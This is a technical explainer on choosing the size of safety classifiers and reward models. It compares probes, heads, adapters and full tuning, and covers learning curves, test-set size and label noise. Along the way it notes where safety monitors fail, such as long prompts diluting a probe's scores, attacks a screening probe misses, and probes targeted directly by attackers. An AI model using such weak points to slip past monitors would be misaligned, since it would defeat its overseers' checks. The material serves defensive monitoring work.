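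Probes can work with very few harmful examples. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers from 1 to 10 positive examples. Using hundreds or thousands of negative examples, rather than equal numbers of positives and negatives, raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. With 50 to 150 positives, the extra negatives made almost no difference. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, and the researchers kept only examples that the underlying model already judged correctly, so a subtler kind of harm would probably need more positive examples.

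Whether a larger probe is better depends on the number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) compared a probe on the last token at one layer with a probe on every token at all layers. On Qwen2.5-7B, these have 3,584 and 100,352 weights. On Qwen2.5-32B, the small probe had lower error at telling true statements from false ones with up to about 9,100 labels, and the large probe had lower error with more. The one-in-ten rule would have required at least a million labels of each class for the large probe.

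Overfitting is often a minor problem for probes on a large model. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. After 1,000 passes through the training data, they saw no more than mild overfitting on validation sets. Their main difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, where averaging diluted the scores of a few harmful tokens. Using the highest-scoring token instead of a weighted average improved results on long prompts without adding parameters. The performance of non-linear probes also varied a lot with their random starting weights, so the researchers trained many and chose among them using validation data.

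### Larger heads on a frozen network

A head can have many more weights than a linear probe without changing the pretrained network. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) compares three heads on Llama-3.2-3B. The smallest pools the activations over all tokens and layers and applies a linear classifier. The middle one learns how much weight to give each token and layer, and the largest combines them with small attention modules. The table gives F1 scores on two prompt sets, ToxicChat and WildGuardMix.

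| Trainable parameters | Trained and tested on ToxicChat (%) | Trained and tested on WildGuardMix (%) | Trained on WildGuardMix, tested on ToxicChat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 73.5 | 82.8 | 53.3 |
| 100,000 | 80.5 | 86.0 | 64.8 |
| 35 million | 84.5 | 88.6 | 72.9 |

ToxicChat has about 10,000 prompts, including the test set, so the largest head had more than 3,400 weights for each training prompt. That head still scored highest, and its lead was largest on prompts from a source it hadn't trained on. WildGuard, a fully tuned 7-billion-parameter classifier, scores 88.9% on WildGuardMix, barely more than this head. But the three heads differ in design as well as size, so the extra weights may not account for all of the gains.

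In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2026) extended a linear probe with terms that multiply activations together, then compared it with small neural networks that had the same number of parameters. When trained on WildGuardMix with four base models, the new probes did as well as the networks or better. On some kinds of harm and some models, their accuracy was up to 10% higher than a linear probe's and up to 6% higher than the networks'.

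A larger head can't recover information that the frozen activations lack. *OR Else* (2026) trained a reward head with about a million parameters on a frozen 1-billion-parameter model, using 8,000 comparisons for three epochs. The head ranked only 60–61% of its own training comparisons correctly. That many parameters are more than enough to memorize 8,000 labels, so the head's size doesn't explain the result. The cause may be the small base model, its compression to 4 bits per weight, or the short training. A developer who sees this kind of underfitting should try a better base model or unfreeze some layers before collecting more labels.

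### Retraining the last layers

Another option is to copy the last few layers of the chatbot's network and train the copy as a classifier, which shares all the earlier computation with the chatbot. Cunningham and colleagues compared this with probes and with separate classifiers, using the 70,000 synthetic prompts about biological weapons described earlier, half of which were harmful. They trained for one epoch, or about 2,200 batches of 32 prompts.

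The separate classifiers were smaller, fully tuned models that cost about 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% as much to run as the large model. The harmful part of the test set had about 4,000 prompts built from dangerous questions, some disguised in ways absent from training, and another 2,500 that people had written to break earlier safeguards. The results were as follows:

- Retraining one layer of the large model came close to tuning all of it, and slightly beat the separate classifier at 25% of the cost. The retrained layer itself cost roughly 4%, an illustrative figure because the company keeps the model's design secret.
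- Retraining more layers, up to 16, brought no clear improvement, as mentioned earlier.
- The two best linear probes fell between the separate classifiers at 2% and 9% of the cost.
- A probe that averaged the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier.

One of the two best probes was trained the same way as the worst one, on activations averaged over the prompt. At inference, however, the researchers used the better probe to score each token, then smoothed the scores and took the highest. So two probes with the same number of weights and the same training data can perform very differently, depending on how the developer combines the token scores.

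The partly trained models had about the same validation loss as much smaller models but did far better on the test. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the large pretrained base helps with unfamiliar attacks, a benefit that doesn't show up on the familiar validation prompts. A developer comparing these options therefore needs validation data with kinds of attack that the training set lacks.

The best learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. A developer who used one rate for every setting could therefore mistake the effect of a badly chosen rate for an effect of size.

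The experiment covers one narrow topic and a fixed set of attacks. The attackers were working against other safeguards and had no access to these classifiers. A probe might do worse against someone who targets it directly, partly because it relies on the activations of the model under attack. The smaller classifiers could also have been stronger with more pretraining data, since the researchers pretrained each on an amount proportional to its size, and small models can benefit from much more.

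### Adapters and their capacity

LoRA leaves each weight matrix W in place and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices, so the layer uses

W + γBA,

where γ is a fixed scaling factor. If W has d_in inputs and d_out outputs, A has r × d_in weights and B has d_out × r. The rank r therefore sets the trainable count at r(d_in + d_out). For a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 14,336 outputs, a rank-8 adapter trains 147,456 weights instead of 58.7 million.

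In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines tested how large an adapter's rank has to be. They tuned Llama and Qwen models to write answers, using ranks from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate in each case. On small and medium datasets, adapters learned as well as full tuning. When a dataset was too large for an adapter, the adapter's loss kept falling but more slowly than with full tuning, and this slowdown began sooner at lower ranks. An adapter that is too small may therefore show no obvious plateau, so the developer can detect the problem only by training a larger one for comparison.

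Safety classifiers should rarely exceed an adapter's capacity. Schulman and colleagues argue that an adapter has enough capacity if it has more trainable parameters than there are bits of information to learn. A rank-1 adapter on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, while 50,000 harmful-or-harmless labels contain at most one bit each, so the adapter has about 60 times as many parameters as it needs. The same calculation applies to a reward model trained on 50,000 comparisons. But if a developer also trains the classifier to explain its labels, every token of the explanation carries information, and the number of parameters needed can rise a thousandfold.

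In studies of text generation, the limit appears sooner. Baseten, a company that hosts AI models, found that ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind full tuning at 30,000 examples, while higher ranks kept up. *Data Quality over Capacity* (2026) reports that storing the contents of twice as many documents required about twice the rank. That result comes from 99 documents and a single random seed. Memorizing documents also takes far more capacity than labelling prompts.

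Where the developer puts the adapter also matters. In the Thinking Machines experiments, an adapter with 0.24 billion parameters on the MLP layers beat one with 0.25 billion on the attention layers, and adapting both was no better than adapting the MLP layers alone. This is consistent with Tan and colleagues, who measured higher storage per parameter on MLP layers.

Raising the rank may add weights that training barely uses. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) measures an update's effective rank, which is the number of directions in which it substantially changes a matrix. The effective rank grew more slowly than the rank the developer chose, and the last layers often used the smallest share of the chosen rank. *Data Quality over Capacity* found that larger adapters needed a lower learning rate and seemed to lose accuracy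 without one, so a high rank can look worse than it is. Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. That rate was about ten times the best rate for full tuning, so a developer who moves from an adapter to full tuning has to search for the rate again.

### Tuning every weight

Full tuning can make changes that a small adapter can't. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a finding that the weight changes from full tuning have 10 to 100 times the rank of typical adapters. This could matter if the task is far from anything in pretraining, such as a language or cipher that the network handles badly.

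On many tasks the extra changes don't improve the result. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) compares adapters with full tuning on image networks, using three random seeds for each setting. An adapter with 786,000 trainable weights matched full tuning of 300 million weights, within the noise. In earlier single-seed runs, adapters had seemed to need a large network to match full tuning, but the difference disappeared when the runs were repeated. Results from full tuning also varied about twice as much between seeds. These figures may not carry over from images to text, but a developer with few labels should expect to need several runs to judge full tuning fairly.

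Full tuning also takes more computation than LoRA, which Thinking Machines estimates needs about two-thirds as much. Full tuning often requires ten times as many chips as running the model, mostly because it needs more memory. A company can keep many LoRA adapters on one server with a single copy of the base network, whereas every fully tuned classifier is a separate model.

### The size of the pretrained network

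A developer can train 4,097 weights on an 8-billion-parameter network or all the weights of a model a tenth of that size. The size of the base and the number of trained weights are separate choices, and they have different effects. Wu and Wei measured the effect of the base by fitting probes to 20 models with 32 to 1 million labels each. Their error measure is 1 − AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing. For the all-layer probe on Qwen2.5 models and the true-or-false task, they fitted

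error = F + (0.5 − F) × 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N), with F = 0.15 × N^(−0.22),

where N is the size of the base in billions of parameters and D is the number of labels. F is the error floor, and it falls by about 14% each time the base doubles in size. With 1,000 labels, the formula gives an error of about 0.32 for a 7-billion-parameter base and 0.18 for a 72-billion-parameter one. With 10,000 labels, the errors are 0.14 and 0.08.

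A larger base model therefore needed fewer labels. The formula's predictions typically differ from the measured errors by about 0.03, and its constants vary by model family. Doubling the base model's size lowered the floor by 24% for Qwen3.5 but only 7% for Ministral-3.

Training more weights also lowers the floor. For the 32-billion-parameter model, Wu and Wei predicted a floor of 0.077 with the single-layer probe and 0.065 with the all-layer probe. Doubling the size of the base model lowers the floor by about as much, but the larger probe needs more labels to reach its lower floor.

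Other experiments show less benefit from a larger base. When Meyoyan and Del Corro moved their largest head from the 3-billion-parameter model to larger ones, its F1 on ToxicChat went from 84.5% to 86.2% with 20 billion parameters and 83.8% with 30 billion. Those larger models use only 3 to 4 billion parameters per token, which may be why the head gained so little. *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) describes 400-million-parameter reward models, trained with adapters and frozen early layers, that compete with models over 175 times larger at judging reasoning and safety. They did worse on ordinary conversation, and attempts to make one small model that was good at everything failed.

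Relevant prior training may matter more than the size of the base model. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from Ant Group, trained small classification heads on top of a frozen Llama Guard 3 to detect attacks on AI agents, such as hidden instructions that make an agent leak data. Llama Guard 3 was built to detect harmful content, not these attacks, but with the new heads it outperformed every other company's classifier on the paper's three benchmarks. Adding a head for a new risk also leaves the existing detectors unchanged, whereas retraining the shared network could change them.

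### Using a probe to screen traffic

A developer can combine options by using a probe that takes little compute to check everything and pass doubtful cases to a larger classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes such a cascade, which Anthropic tested on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe on the model's activations scores every exchange as the model writes. About 5.5% of traffic goes on to a classifier tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system then combines the two scores.

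In earlier tests on Claude Sonnet 4, the probe nearly matched the Haiku classifier at stopping recorded attacks, although it flagged more harmless scientific questions. It did best with activations from all layers. Training it on more than about a quarter of the available data brought no improvement. The two classifiers made different mistakes, so averaging their scores stopped more attacks than using either alone.

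The cascade added about a fortieth as much computation as running a classifier on every exchange. In roughly 198,000 attempts to break it, testers found one serious weakness, compared with two in 226,000 attempts against the single classifier. Those counts are too small to show that the cascade is safer, but there is no sign that it is weaker. Kramár and colleagues also found that a probe that passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than either one alone, though the error bars were wide.

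The screening probe can have a fairly high false-positive rate, because a flag only adds some computation. Its false negatives matter more, since an attack that the probe scores as harmless never reaches the larger classifier.

### Choosing by the number of labels

The table gives starting points for a safety classifier on a capable base network. There is little direct evidence on how adapters, retrained layers and full tuning perform with only hundreds of labels, so those entries are based on how much each method can memorize and how much its results vary between runs.

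| What the developer trains | Hundreds of labels | Thousands | Tens of thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer | Best first choice, with strong weight decay | Competitive and cheap to refit | Extra labels may stop helping; still useful for screening |
| All-layer probe or larger head | Usually too few labels to benefit from the extra weights | Compare with the single-layer probe | Often better than the single-layer probe |
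| Last layer | Can memorize every label | Try it if probes underfit | Close to full tuning in Anthropic's experiment |
| Adapter | Can memorize every label, even at rank 1 | A low rank has ample capacity | Compare two ranks to check capacity |
| All weights | Expensive, with unstable results | Try it if the base handles the inputs badly | Reasonable for a separate classifier |

For a reward model, the same order is a sensible place to start, but a linear head on a small base may underfit even with thousands of comparisons. Each option a developer compares needs its own learning rate and at least three training runs. If training more weights improves the result by less than the difference between runs of the same option, the option that trains fewer weights is the better choice at that amount of data.

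## Measuring learning curves to find the supportable size

With learning curves for several model sizes on one chart, a developer can see which size does best at each amount of data and whether more labels or more parameters would help. The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the test set before training anything. Keep all examples that share a prompt on the same side of the split, and keep at least one whole source, such as one annotation company or one collection of attacks, out of training. Set aside a separate validation set for tuning.
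2. Draw nested training subsets, each containing the last and twice as large. With 40,000 labelled examples, the sizes might be 1,250, 2,500, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000. Draw whole prompts, and keep the share of harmful examples constant.
3. Train each candidate size on each subset, with a newly tuned learning rate and at least three random seeds.
4. Plot the test error and the training error against the number of examples, with logarithmic axes and bars for the spread between runs.
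5. Fit a curve for each candidate, leaving out the largest subset.
6. Use the fitted curve to predict the error on the largest subset, and compare the prediction with the measured error.

Nested subsets imitate the way a dataset grows as annotators work, which is why *In Search of Best Learning Curve Model* (Nguyen, 2022) used them. But an unusual first subset affects all the later ones, so it's better to draw a new nested series for each seed. The spread between runs then includes the effect of the data sample, except at the largest size, where every series contains the same examples.

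Retuning matters because the best settings can depend strongly on the amount of data. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, warn that tuning once and keeping the settings will produce worse curves than the model can achieve. The number of passes through the data also needs retuning. A subset of 1,250 prompts in batches of 32 provides only 39 updates per pass, so it may need several passes even if one is enough for the full set.

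The procedure takes less computation than it appears to, because the six subsets add up to 78,750 examples, about twice the full set. Suppose the developer tries three learning rates with one seed on each subset, then trains two more seeds at the best rate. If every run makes one pass through its subset, each candidate takes about ten times as much computation as a single run on the full set.

### How large the test set has to be

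A reward model with true accuracy p won't score exactly p on a finite test set. With m independent comparisons, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/m).

An accuracy of 70% measured on 1,000 comparisons has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 67% to 73%.

Small differences between models take many more comparisons to detect. Suppose one model is better by 1.1 points, about what doubling the training comparisons added in one published experiment. If the developer tests the two models on separate sets of m comparisons each, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3/m). For 1.1 points to equal two standard errors, m has to be about 13,900.

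Testing both models on the same comparisons takes far fewer. Both will get most of the easy comparisons right and most of the mislabelled ones wrong, and these shared results cancel when the developer subtracts one accuracy from the other. The difference depends only on comparisons that exactly one model gets right. If these are a share q of the test set and the true difference is δ, the standard error is

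√((q − δ²)/m).

If q is 10%, a single test set needs about 3,300 comparisons for 1.1 points to equal two standard errors. If q is 5%, it needs about 1,650. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, q would be 42%, and the developer would again need about 13,900 comparisons, though both models could be tested on the same set.

Even then, the developer would detect the difference only about half the time, because chance is as likely to lower the measured difference as to raise it. Doubling the test set raises the chance of detection to about 80%. Repeated prompts make differences harder to detect. If 1,000 comparisons cover 250 prompts, four for each, and errors on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 1.9 times as large as it would be with independent errors. The standard error at 70% accuracy rises from 1.4 to 2.0 points.

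Only the harmful prompts in a test set count toward a safety classifier's detection rate. If 100 of 1,000 test prompts are harmful and the classifier detects 90% of them, the standard error is 3 points, about three times what a developer might expect from all 1,000 prompts.

A larger test set does not reduce the variation between training runs. To limit the effect of that variation, the developer can give both candidates the same seeds and training subsets and compare them run by run. *LCDB 1.1*, a database of learning curves (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025), uses paired tests of this kind to decide whether a rise in a curve is real. With three pairs of runs, a 95% margin is 4.3 standard errors instead of the usual two. For example, gains of 1.4, 0.6 and 1.3 points average 1.1, with a margin of nearly 1.1, so they are barely enough to show a gain. With five pairs, the margin falls to 2.8 standard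 errors.

### Fitting the curve

The usual formula for a learning curve is a power law with a floor:

error(n) = E + A n^(−a).

Here n is the number of training examples and E is the error floor, which remains however much data the developer adds. A sets the size of the error that more data can remove, and a sets how quickly that error shrinks. Each doubling of n multiplies the removable error by 2^(−a), so if a is 0.5, quadrupling the data halves it.

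Theoretical studies often predict an exponent of 0.5 or 1, according to *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). Its experiments on translation, language modelling, images and speech found slower improvement, with exponents that Viering and Loog give as 0.07 to 0.35. At those rates, doubling the training data removes between 5% and 22% of the error above the floor. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the exponent from statistics of the text itself, but its theory covers language models trained from scratch to predict text, so the developer of a classifier or reward model still has to measure the exponent.

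A power law can predict error well at training sizes slightly beyond those measured. Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, tested this on 16 image classifiers by leaving out one training size at a time. Their predictions of the error at 400 images per class, based on sizes of 25 to 200, were typically off by 0.85 percentage points. Their method gave less total weight to sizes with noisier results, regardless of how many runs each size had. Without the weights, the predictions were typically off by 1.26 points.

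The fitted constants are much less reliable than the predictions. Hoiem and colleagues fitted a curve to four points, then redrew the points within their measurement noise and fitted again, 100 times in all. The estimated error at the measured sizes stayed stable, but the estimated floor varied widely, because curves with different floors can nearly match over the measured range. For example, two invented curves, 0.20 + 5n^(−0.5) and roughly 0.15 + 1.25n^(−0.27), differ by less than 0.005 between n = 2,000 and n = 16,000, although their floors are 0.20 and 0.15.

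| Training examples | Error on curve A (%) | Error on curve B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 5,000 | 27.1 | 27.4 |
| 10,000 | 25.0 | 25.3 |
| 20,000 | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| 40,000 | 22.5 | 22.1 |
| 160,000 | 21.3 | 19.9 |
| No limit | 20.0 | 15.0 |

A developer with measurements up to 20,000 examples and a test set of 1,000 comparisons couldn't tell these curves apart. Either curve gives a usable estimate for 40,000 examples. But their floors differ by five points, so four measurements aren't enough to justify reporting a floor or rejecting a model because of one.

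Hoiem and colleagues suggest describing a curve by two steadier numbers. One is e, the error with the full training set. The other, β, measures how much the error depends on the amount of data, and equals 2aA n^(−a) at the full training size. With k times as much data,

new error ≈ e + (1/√k − 1)β.

If e is 28% and β is 6 points, twice as much data should lower the error to about 26.2%, and four times as much to 25%. If two models have the same error today, the one with the larger β should improve more with additional labels and worsen more if the developer has to discard some.

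### Reading the curves

If test error is still falling when the training set reaches its full size, more labels of the same kind should help. The developer can use the fitted curve to estimate the gain from doubling the training set and compare it with the cost of the extra labels.

A flat learning curve can have several causes, and the training error helps distinguish them. If training and test error have levelled off close together but too high, the model is underfitting or the labels conflict. The developer can try a larger head or a better base network, and if these level off at the same error, conflicting labels become the most likely cause. If training error is far below test error, the model is overfitting, and the developer should first try stronger regularization or fewer trainable weights.

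A curve may also be flat because the developer has only measured its beginning. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, tuned 30 pretrained models with between 100 million and 7 billion parameters. They used training sets that doubled from 200 examples to about 1.6 million, with three runs at each size and a search for the best learning rate. At first the loss fell slowly, and only with more data did it settle into the steeper decline of a power law. *LENSLLM* (2025) describes the same two phases. Lin and colleagues fitted both with

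loss(D) = E + B/(D₀ + D^β),

where D is the number of training examples and β is now an exponent. D₀ stands for what the model had already learned about the task in pretraining. While D^β is small compared with D₀, new examples change the loss very little. This formula had a typical fitting error of 0.007, against 0.036 for an ordinary power law with the same number of constants.

Those experiments measured loss on generated text in translation, summarization and instruction-following tasks, so their constants don't apply to classifiers. But the formula that Wu and Wei fitted to safety probes has the same shape, with an exponent of 1. For a 7-billion-parameter base, it implies that doubling the labels from 100 to 200 removes 7% of the error above the floor, while doubling them from 3,200 to 6,400 removes 42%. A developer who stopped at 200 labels could easily conclude that more labelling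 would be a waste of money.

When two models' learning curves cross, the better model depends on the amount of training data. Viering and Loog describe a comparison of logistic regression with decision trees in which the curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets. Logistic regression, the simpler method, was better with few examples, and the trees were better with many. The curves for Wu and Wei's probes crossed in the same way at about 9,100 labels. Neither a comparison at one training size nor an average over the whole curve can reveal a crossing. If the curves for a small and a large head are converging at the largest training size measured, the larger head may soon be the better choice and is worth keeping as a candidate for when more labels arrive.

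### Finding the supportable size

The measurements form a grid, with a row for each model size and a column for each amount of data. To find the supportable size for a given amount of data, the developer goes down that column and compares each size with the best of the smaller ones. The supportable size is the largest one that outperforms the best smaller size by more than the noise, for instance by two standard errors of the paired difference. Comparing with the best smaller size, rather than the next smaller one, avoids stopping too early if double descent causes one bad result in the middle. With many candidates, one may score best by luck, so the developer should choose on validation data and confirm the choice on the test set.

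An invented formula shows how the answer changes with the amount of data. Suppose that the test loss of a small classification head with P trainable parameters is

error(P, n) = E + 2P^(−1/2) + 0.5P/n.

The term 2P^(−1/2) is the error from a head that is too simple for the task, and it shrinks as the head grows. The term 0.5P/n is the error from estimating P weights with only n examples, which grows with the head. To find the lowest point, take the derivative with respect to P and set it to zero:

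−P^(−3/2) + 0.5/n = 0, so P* = (2n)^(2/3).

The best size P* is about 740 parameters with 10,000 examples and about 2,950 with 80,000, so eight times as much data supports four times as many parameters. The table gives the error above the floor E for some sizes a developer might try.

| Trainable parameters | Error above the floor, 10,000 examples | Error above the floor, 80,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
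| 250 | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| 500 | 0.114 | 0.093 |
| 1,000 | 0.113 | 0.069 |
| 2,000 | 0.145 | 0.057 |
| 4,000 | 0.232 | 0.057 |
| 8,000 | 0.422 | 0.072 |

Suppose the developer can reliably detect differences of 0.005 or more. With 10,000 examples, going from 250 to 500 parameters brings a detectable improvement but going from 500 to 1,000 doesn't, so the supportable size on this grid is 500. With 80,000 examples, it is 2,000. Both are a little below P* because the last improvement before the minimum is too small to detect reliably.

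The exact size matters little near the minimum. A head half or twice as large as P* has 11% to 14% more error above the floor than the best one, so testing sizes that double at each step is enough for most purposes. In this formula, the best number of examples per parameter rises from about 14 with 10,000 examples to 27 with 80,000. If the first term were P^(−b) with a different exponent b, the best size would grow as n^(1/(1+b)), so the developer can't assume that eight times the data always supports four times the parameters.

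The P/n term has a basis in theory. Viering and Loog report a result by Amari and Murata for models fitted by maximum likelihood, such as ordinary logistic regression. With plenty of data, the average cross-entropy is about H + P/(2n) on new examples and about H − P/(2n) on training examples, where H is the lowest loss any model could reach. If the model can't represent the true pattern, H becomes the lowest loss this kind of model can reach, and an effective number of parameters replaces P.

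The gap between the loss on new examples and the loss on the n training examples is about P/n, where P is the number of effective parameters, so multiplying the measured gap by n gives a rough estimate of P. Suppose a probe trained on 10,000 prompts has a loss of 0.22 on those prompts and 0.26 on new ones. The gap of 0.04 implies about 400 effective parameters. The probe could still have 4,097 weights, because strong weight decay can make the effective number much smaller than the total. The estimate is only reasonable when it is well below n, because the theory assumes many examples per effective parameter.

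The formula therefore describes probes and small heads with little regularization fairly well. For tuned pretrained models, the error often levels off as size grows instead of rising, as it did with the retrained layers in Cunningham and colleagues' experiment. Hoiem and colleagues were surprised to find that larger image networks tended to do better, especially with small training sets. With P in the billions and n in the thousands, the term 0.5P/n would predict a far larger error than anyone observes.

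If the error levels off as models get larger, the supportable size is the smallest size on the flat part of the curve. A larger model may be just as accurate, but it costs more to train and run without any measured improvement. If the error is still falling at the largest size on the grid, the grid gives only a lower limit on the supportable size, and the developer should add a larger candidate.

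### The 2020 rule for language models

A well-known formula does relate the size of a language model to the amount of training data. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They measured overfitting as the relative increase in loss over training with practically unlimited data. To keep it below 0.02, which was roughly how much the loss varied between random seeds, they estimated that a model with N parameters needs at least

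D ≈ 5,000 × N^0.74

tokens. N leaves out the weights that turn tokens into activations. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula gives about 23 billion tokens. A model eight times as large needs only about five times as many.

Applying this rule to fine-tuning would lead to models that are far too small. A safety dataset of 50,000 prompts with 200 tokens each contains 10 million tokens, so the rule would allow about 29,000 parameters. The published classifiers described earlier have hundreds of millions or billions of parameters.

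The rule fails here mainly because it describes models that learned all their language from D tokens, whereas a pretrained classifier starts with most of that knowledge. A language model also learns to predict every token, while a classifier may get a single harmful-or-harmless label for a 200-token prompt. So the number of tokens isn't a good measure of how much a classifier can learn from the labelled data, and the loss on predicted text doesn't measure its errors.

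Kaplan and colleagues also note that they used the same regularization throughout, without adjusting it for model or dataset size. Their equation fitted poorly on the smallest dataset, about 20 million tokens, where one pass through the data took only 40 updates and overfitting began very early. Many safety datasets are about that size or smaller. The rule was useful early evidence that data needs can grow more slowly than parameter counts, but its constant of 5,000 and its exponent don't apply to a fine-tuned classifier or reward model.

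### When extrapolation fails

Viering and Loog reviewed decades of work on learning curves and found no formula that fits them all. They consider power laws a good candidate for large neural networks but criticize many of the studies behind that view for not testing alternatives. In one study of decision trees, an exponential curve fitted better than a power law in most cases. An exponential levels off sooner, so the choice of formula can change a decision about buying labels. A developer can fit both and treat any difference between their predictions as a sign that the data are insufficient to decide.

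Repeating the last measured value is also a surprisingly hard baseline to beat. Nguyen compared 16 formulas, including this one, on learning curves from 20 kinds of classifier and 246 datasets. The baseline had the lowest average error, 0.204 on a scale where each curve runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.244 for the next best. A power law with four constants had the best average rank, but occasional very inaccurate predictions raised its average error. Before relying on a fitted curve, the developer should therefore check that it predicts the held-out subset better than the last value does.

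Some curves don't even fall steadily. Yan and colleagues measured learning curves on 72 datasets of the kind found in spreadsheets, with 25 repeats for each curve. About 14% of the curves either rose significantly at some point or broke the usual pattern of diminishing returns, almost twice the previous estimate. The share varied a great deal by method:

| Method | Badly behaved curves (%) |
|---|---|
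| Logistic regression | 5.3 |
| Linear support vector machine | 5.7 |
| Ridge classifier (linear, with a squared loss) | 17.0 |
| Small neural network | 27.9 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7 |

These results are fairly reassuring for a probe trained by logistic regression, since chance alone could produce false alarms in up to 5% of curves. For linear discriminant analysis, the peak came where the number of examples was close to the number of input features, as double descent predicts. For small neural networks, standardizing the inputs removed most of the problem, and some of the peaks came from how the batch size fit the training set size. A developer who sees a bump in the curve for a small head should check the input scaling and the batch size before blaming the labels.

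Yan and colleagues used default settings, and many curves might improve with tuning. Their data also did not involve language models. Still, the consequences they measured would be the same for any curve with these shapes. The fitting error of a power law was typically more than ten times as large for curves that rose as for curves that fell steadily.

They also tested successive halving, a common way to save computation by training every candidate on a little data, dropping the worst and training the rest on more. It nearly always found the best or second-best method when learning curves rarely crossed, but less often when they crossed frequently. Lin and colleagues found that choosing a pretrained model by its results on a small subset could even favour models that would do worse on the full data. To guard against this, the developer can keep at least one large candidate until the final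 training size.

Other learning curves stay flat until the training set reaches a certain size, then improve suddenly. Viering and Loog constructed a dataset with 100 input features, of which 99 were noise and one encoded the label in very small values. A simple linear classifier was no better than guessing until it had about 100 examples, when its error dropped sharply. A developer who stopped at 80 would have predicted no improvement from more data. Yan and colleagues found similar sudden improvements for small neural networks on real data. A safety classifier may behave this way on a rare type of attack if the smaller subsets contain hardly any examples of it, so it's worth plotting the detection rate separately for each type.

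In the opposite case, called dipping, error falls at first and then rises permanently. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) notes that this may surprise many researchers. Viering and Loog explain that dipping requires a model that can't represent the true pattern and a training loss that differs from the plotted measure. Both are common in safety work, where developers train on cross-entropy but judge the classifier by its detection rate at a low false-positive rate. Plotting the loss next to the detection rate shows the mismatch. If the loss keeps improving while detection gets worse, more labels of the same kind probably won't help. Viering and Loog also describe a safeguard that works whatever the cause, which is to keep the existing model until one trained on more data is significantly better on validation data.

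Even a curve without any of these problems supports only a short extrapolation. Predicting the 40,000-example result from the five smaller subsets tests the curve over one doubling of the data. A developer deciding whether to buy eight times as many labels would have to hold out the three largest subsets to test a prediction that far ahead. That would leave three measurements to fit three constants, and a curve can fit three points almost perfectly and still miss the fourth.

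## Adjusting the estimate for data quality

The calculations so far have counted every row of a dataset as one clean, independent example. Most datasets contain less information than that because some labels are wrong, annotators disagree about others, many rows nearly repeat each other, and some kinds of input are missing. A dataset's effective sample size is the number of clean, independent examples that would carry the same information. Using it in place of the row count usually gives a smaller supportable parameter count.

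Some of these problems only slow learning, so more labels can make up for them. Others raise the error floor or teach the model a wrong answer, and more labels of the same kind don't fix that.

| Problem | Effect on the learning curve | Do more rows of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|
| Random labelling mistakes | Error falls more slowly | Yes |
| Mistakes concentrated on one kind of input | The model learns the wrong answer for that kind | No |
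| Real disagreement between annotators | Error measured against individual labels has a higher floor | Only until the model has learned how opinion divides |
| Repeated or correlated examples | Error falls more slowly | Yes, but each row adds little |
| Narrow coverage | Error stays high on the missing inputs, and a test set from the same source doesn't show it | No |

### Random mistakes

In 1988, the computer scientists Dana Angluin and Philip Laird worked out how many more examples a learner needs when some labels are wrong at random. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a proof of their result. Suppose that random mistakes have flipped a fraction h of the labels, with h below one half. A model with true error e disagrees with a label when the model is wrong and the label is right, or the other way round:

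measured error = (1 − h)e + h(1 − e) = h + (1 − 2h)e.

If h, the fraction of labels that are wrong, is 20%, a model with a true error of 5% has a measured error of 23%, and a model with a true error of 10% has a measured error of 26%. The better model still scores better, but the gap shrinks from five points to three. In general, label errors multiply the gap by 1 − 2h. Because chance variation in the measured error falls with the square root of the number of examples, detecting the smaller gap takes 1/(1 − 2h)² times as many examples.

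The full theorem concerns a finite set H of possible models, one of which is perfectly accurate. A developer who picks the model that disagrees with the fewest training labels gets a true error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of examples m satisfies

m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / [ε²(1 − 2h)²].

For an output layer with 4,097 weights of 16 bits each, a 10% error and 95% confidence, this bound gives about 9 million clean examples, or 25 million at 20% noise. Like the other worst-case bounds, it requires far more data than developers need in practice, so the ratio between the two numbers is more useful than either number. That ratio doesn't depend on the details of the bound. The version based on VC dimension in *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) has the same factor of 1/(1 − 2h)².

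| Labels flipped | Effective sample size as a share of rows | Rows needed to match 10,000 clean ones |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 12,300 |
| 10% | 64% | 15,600 |
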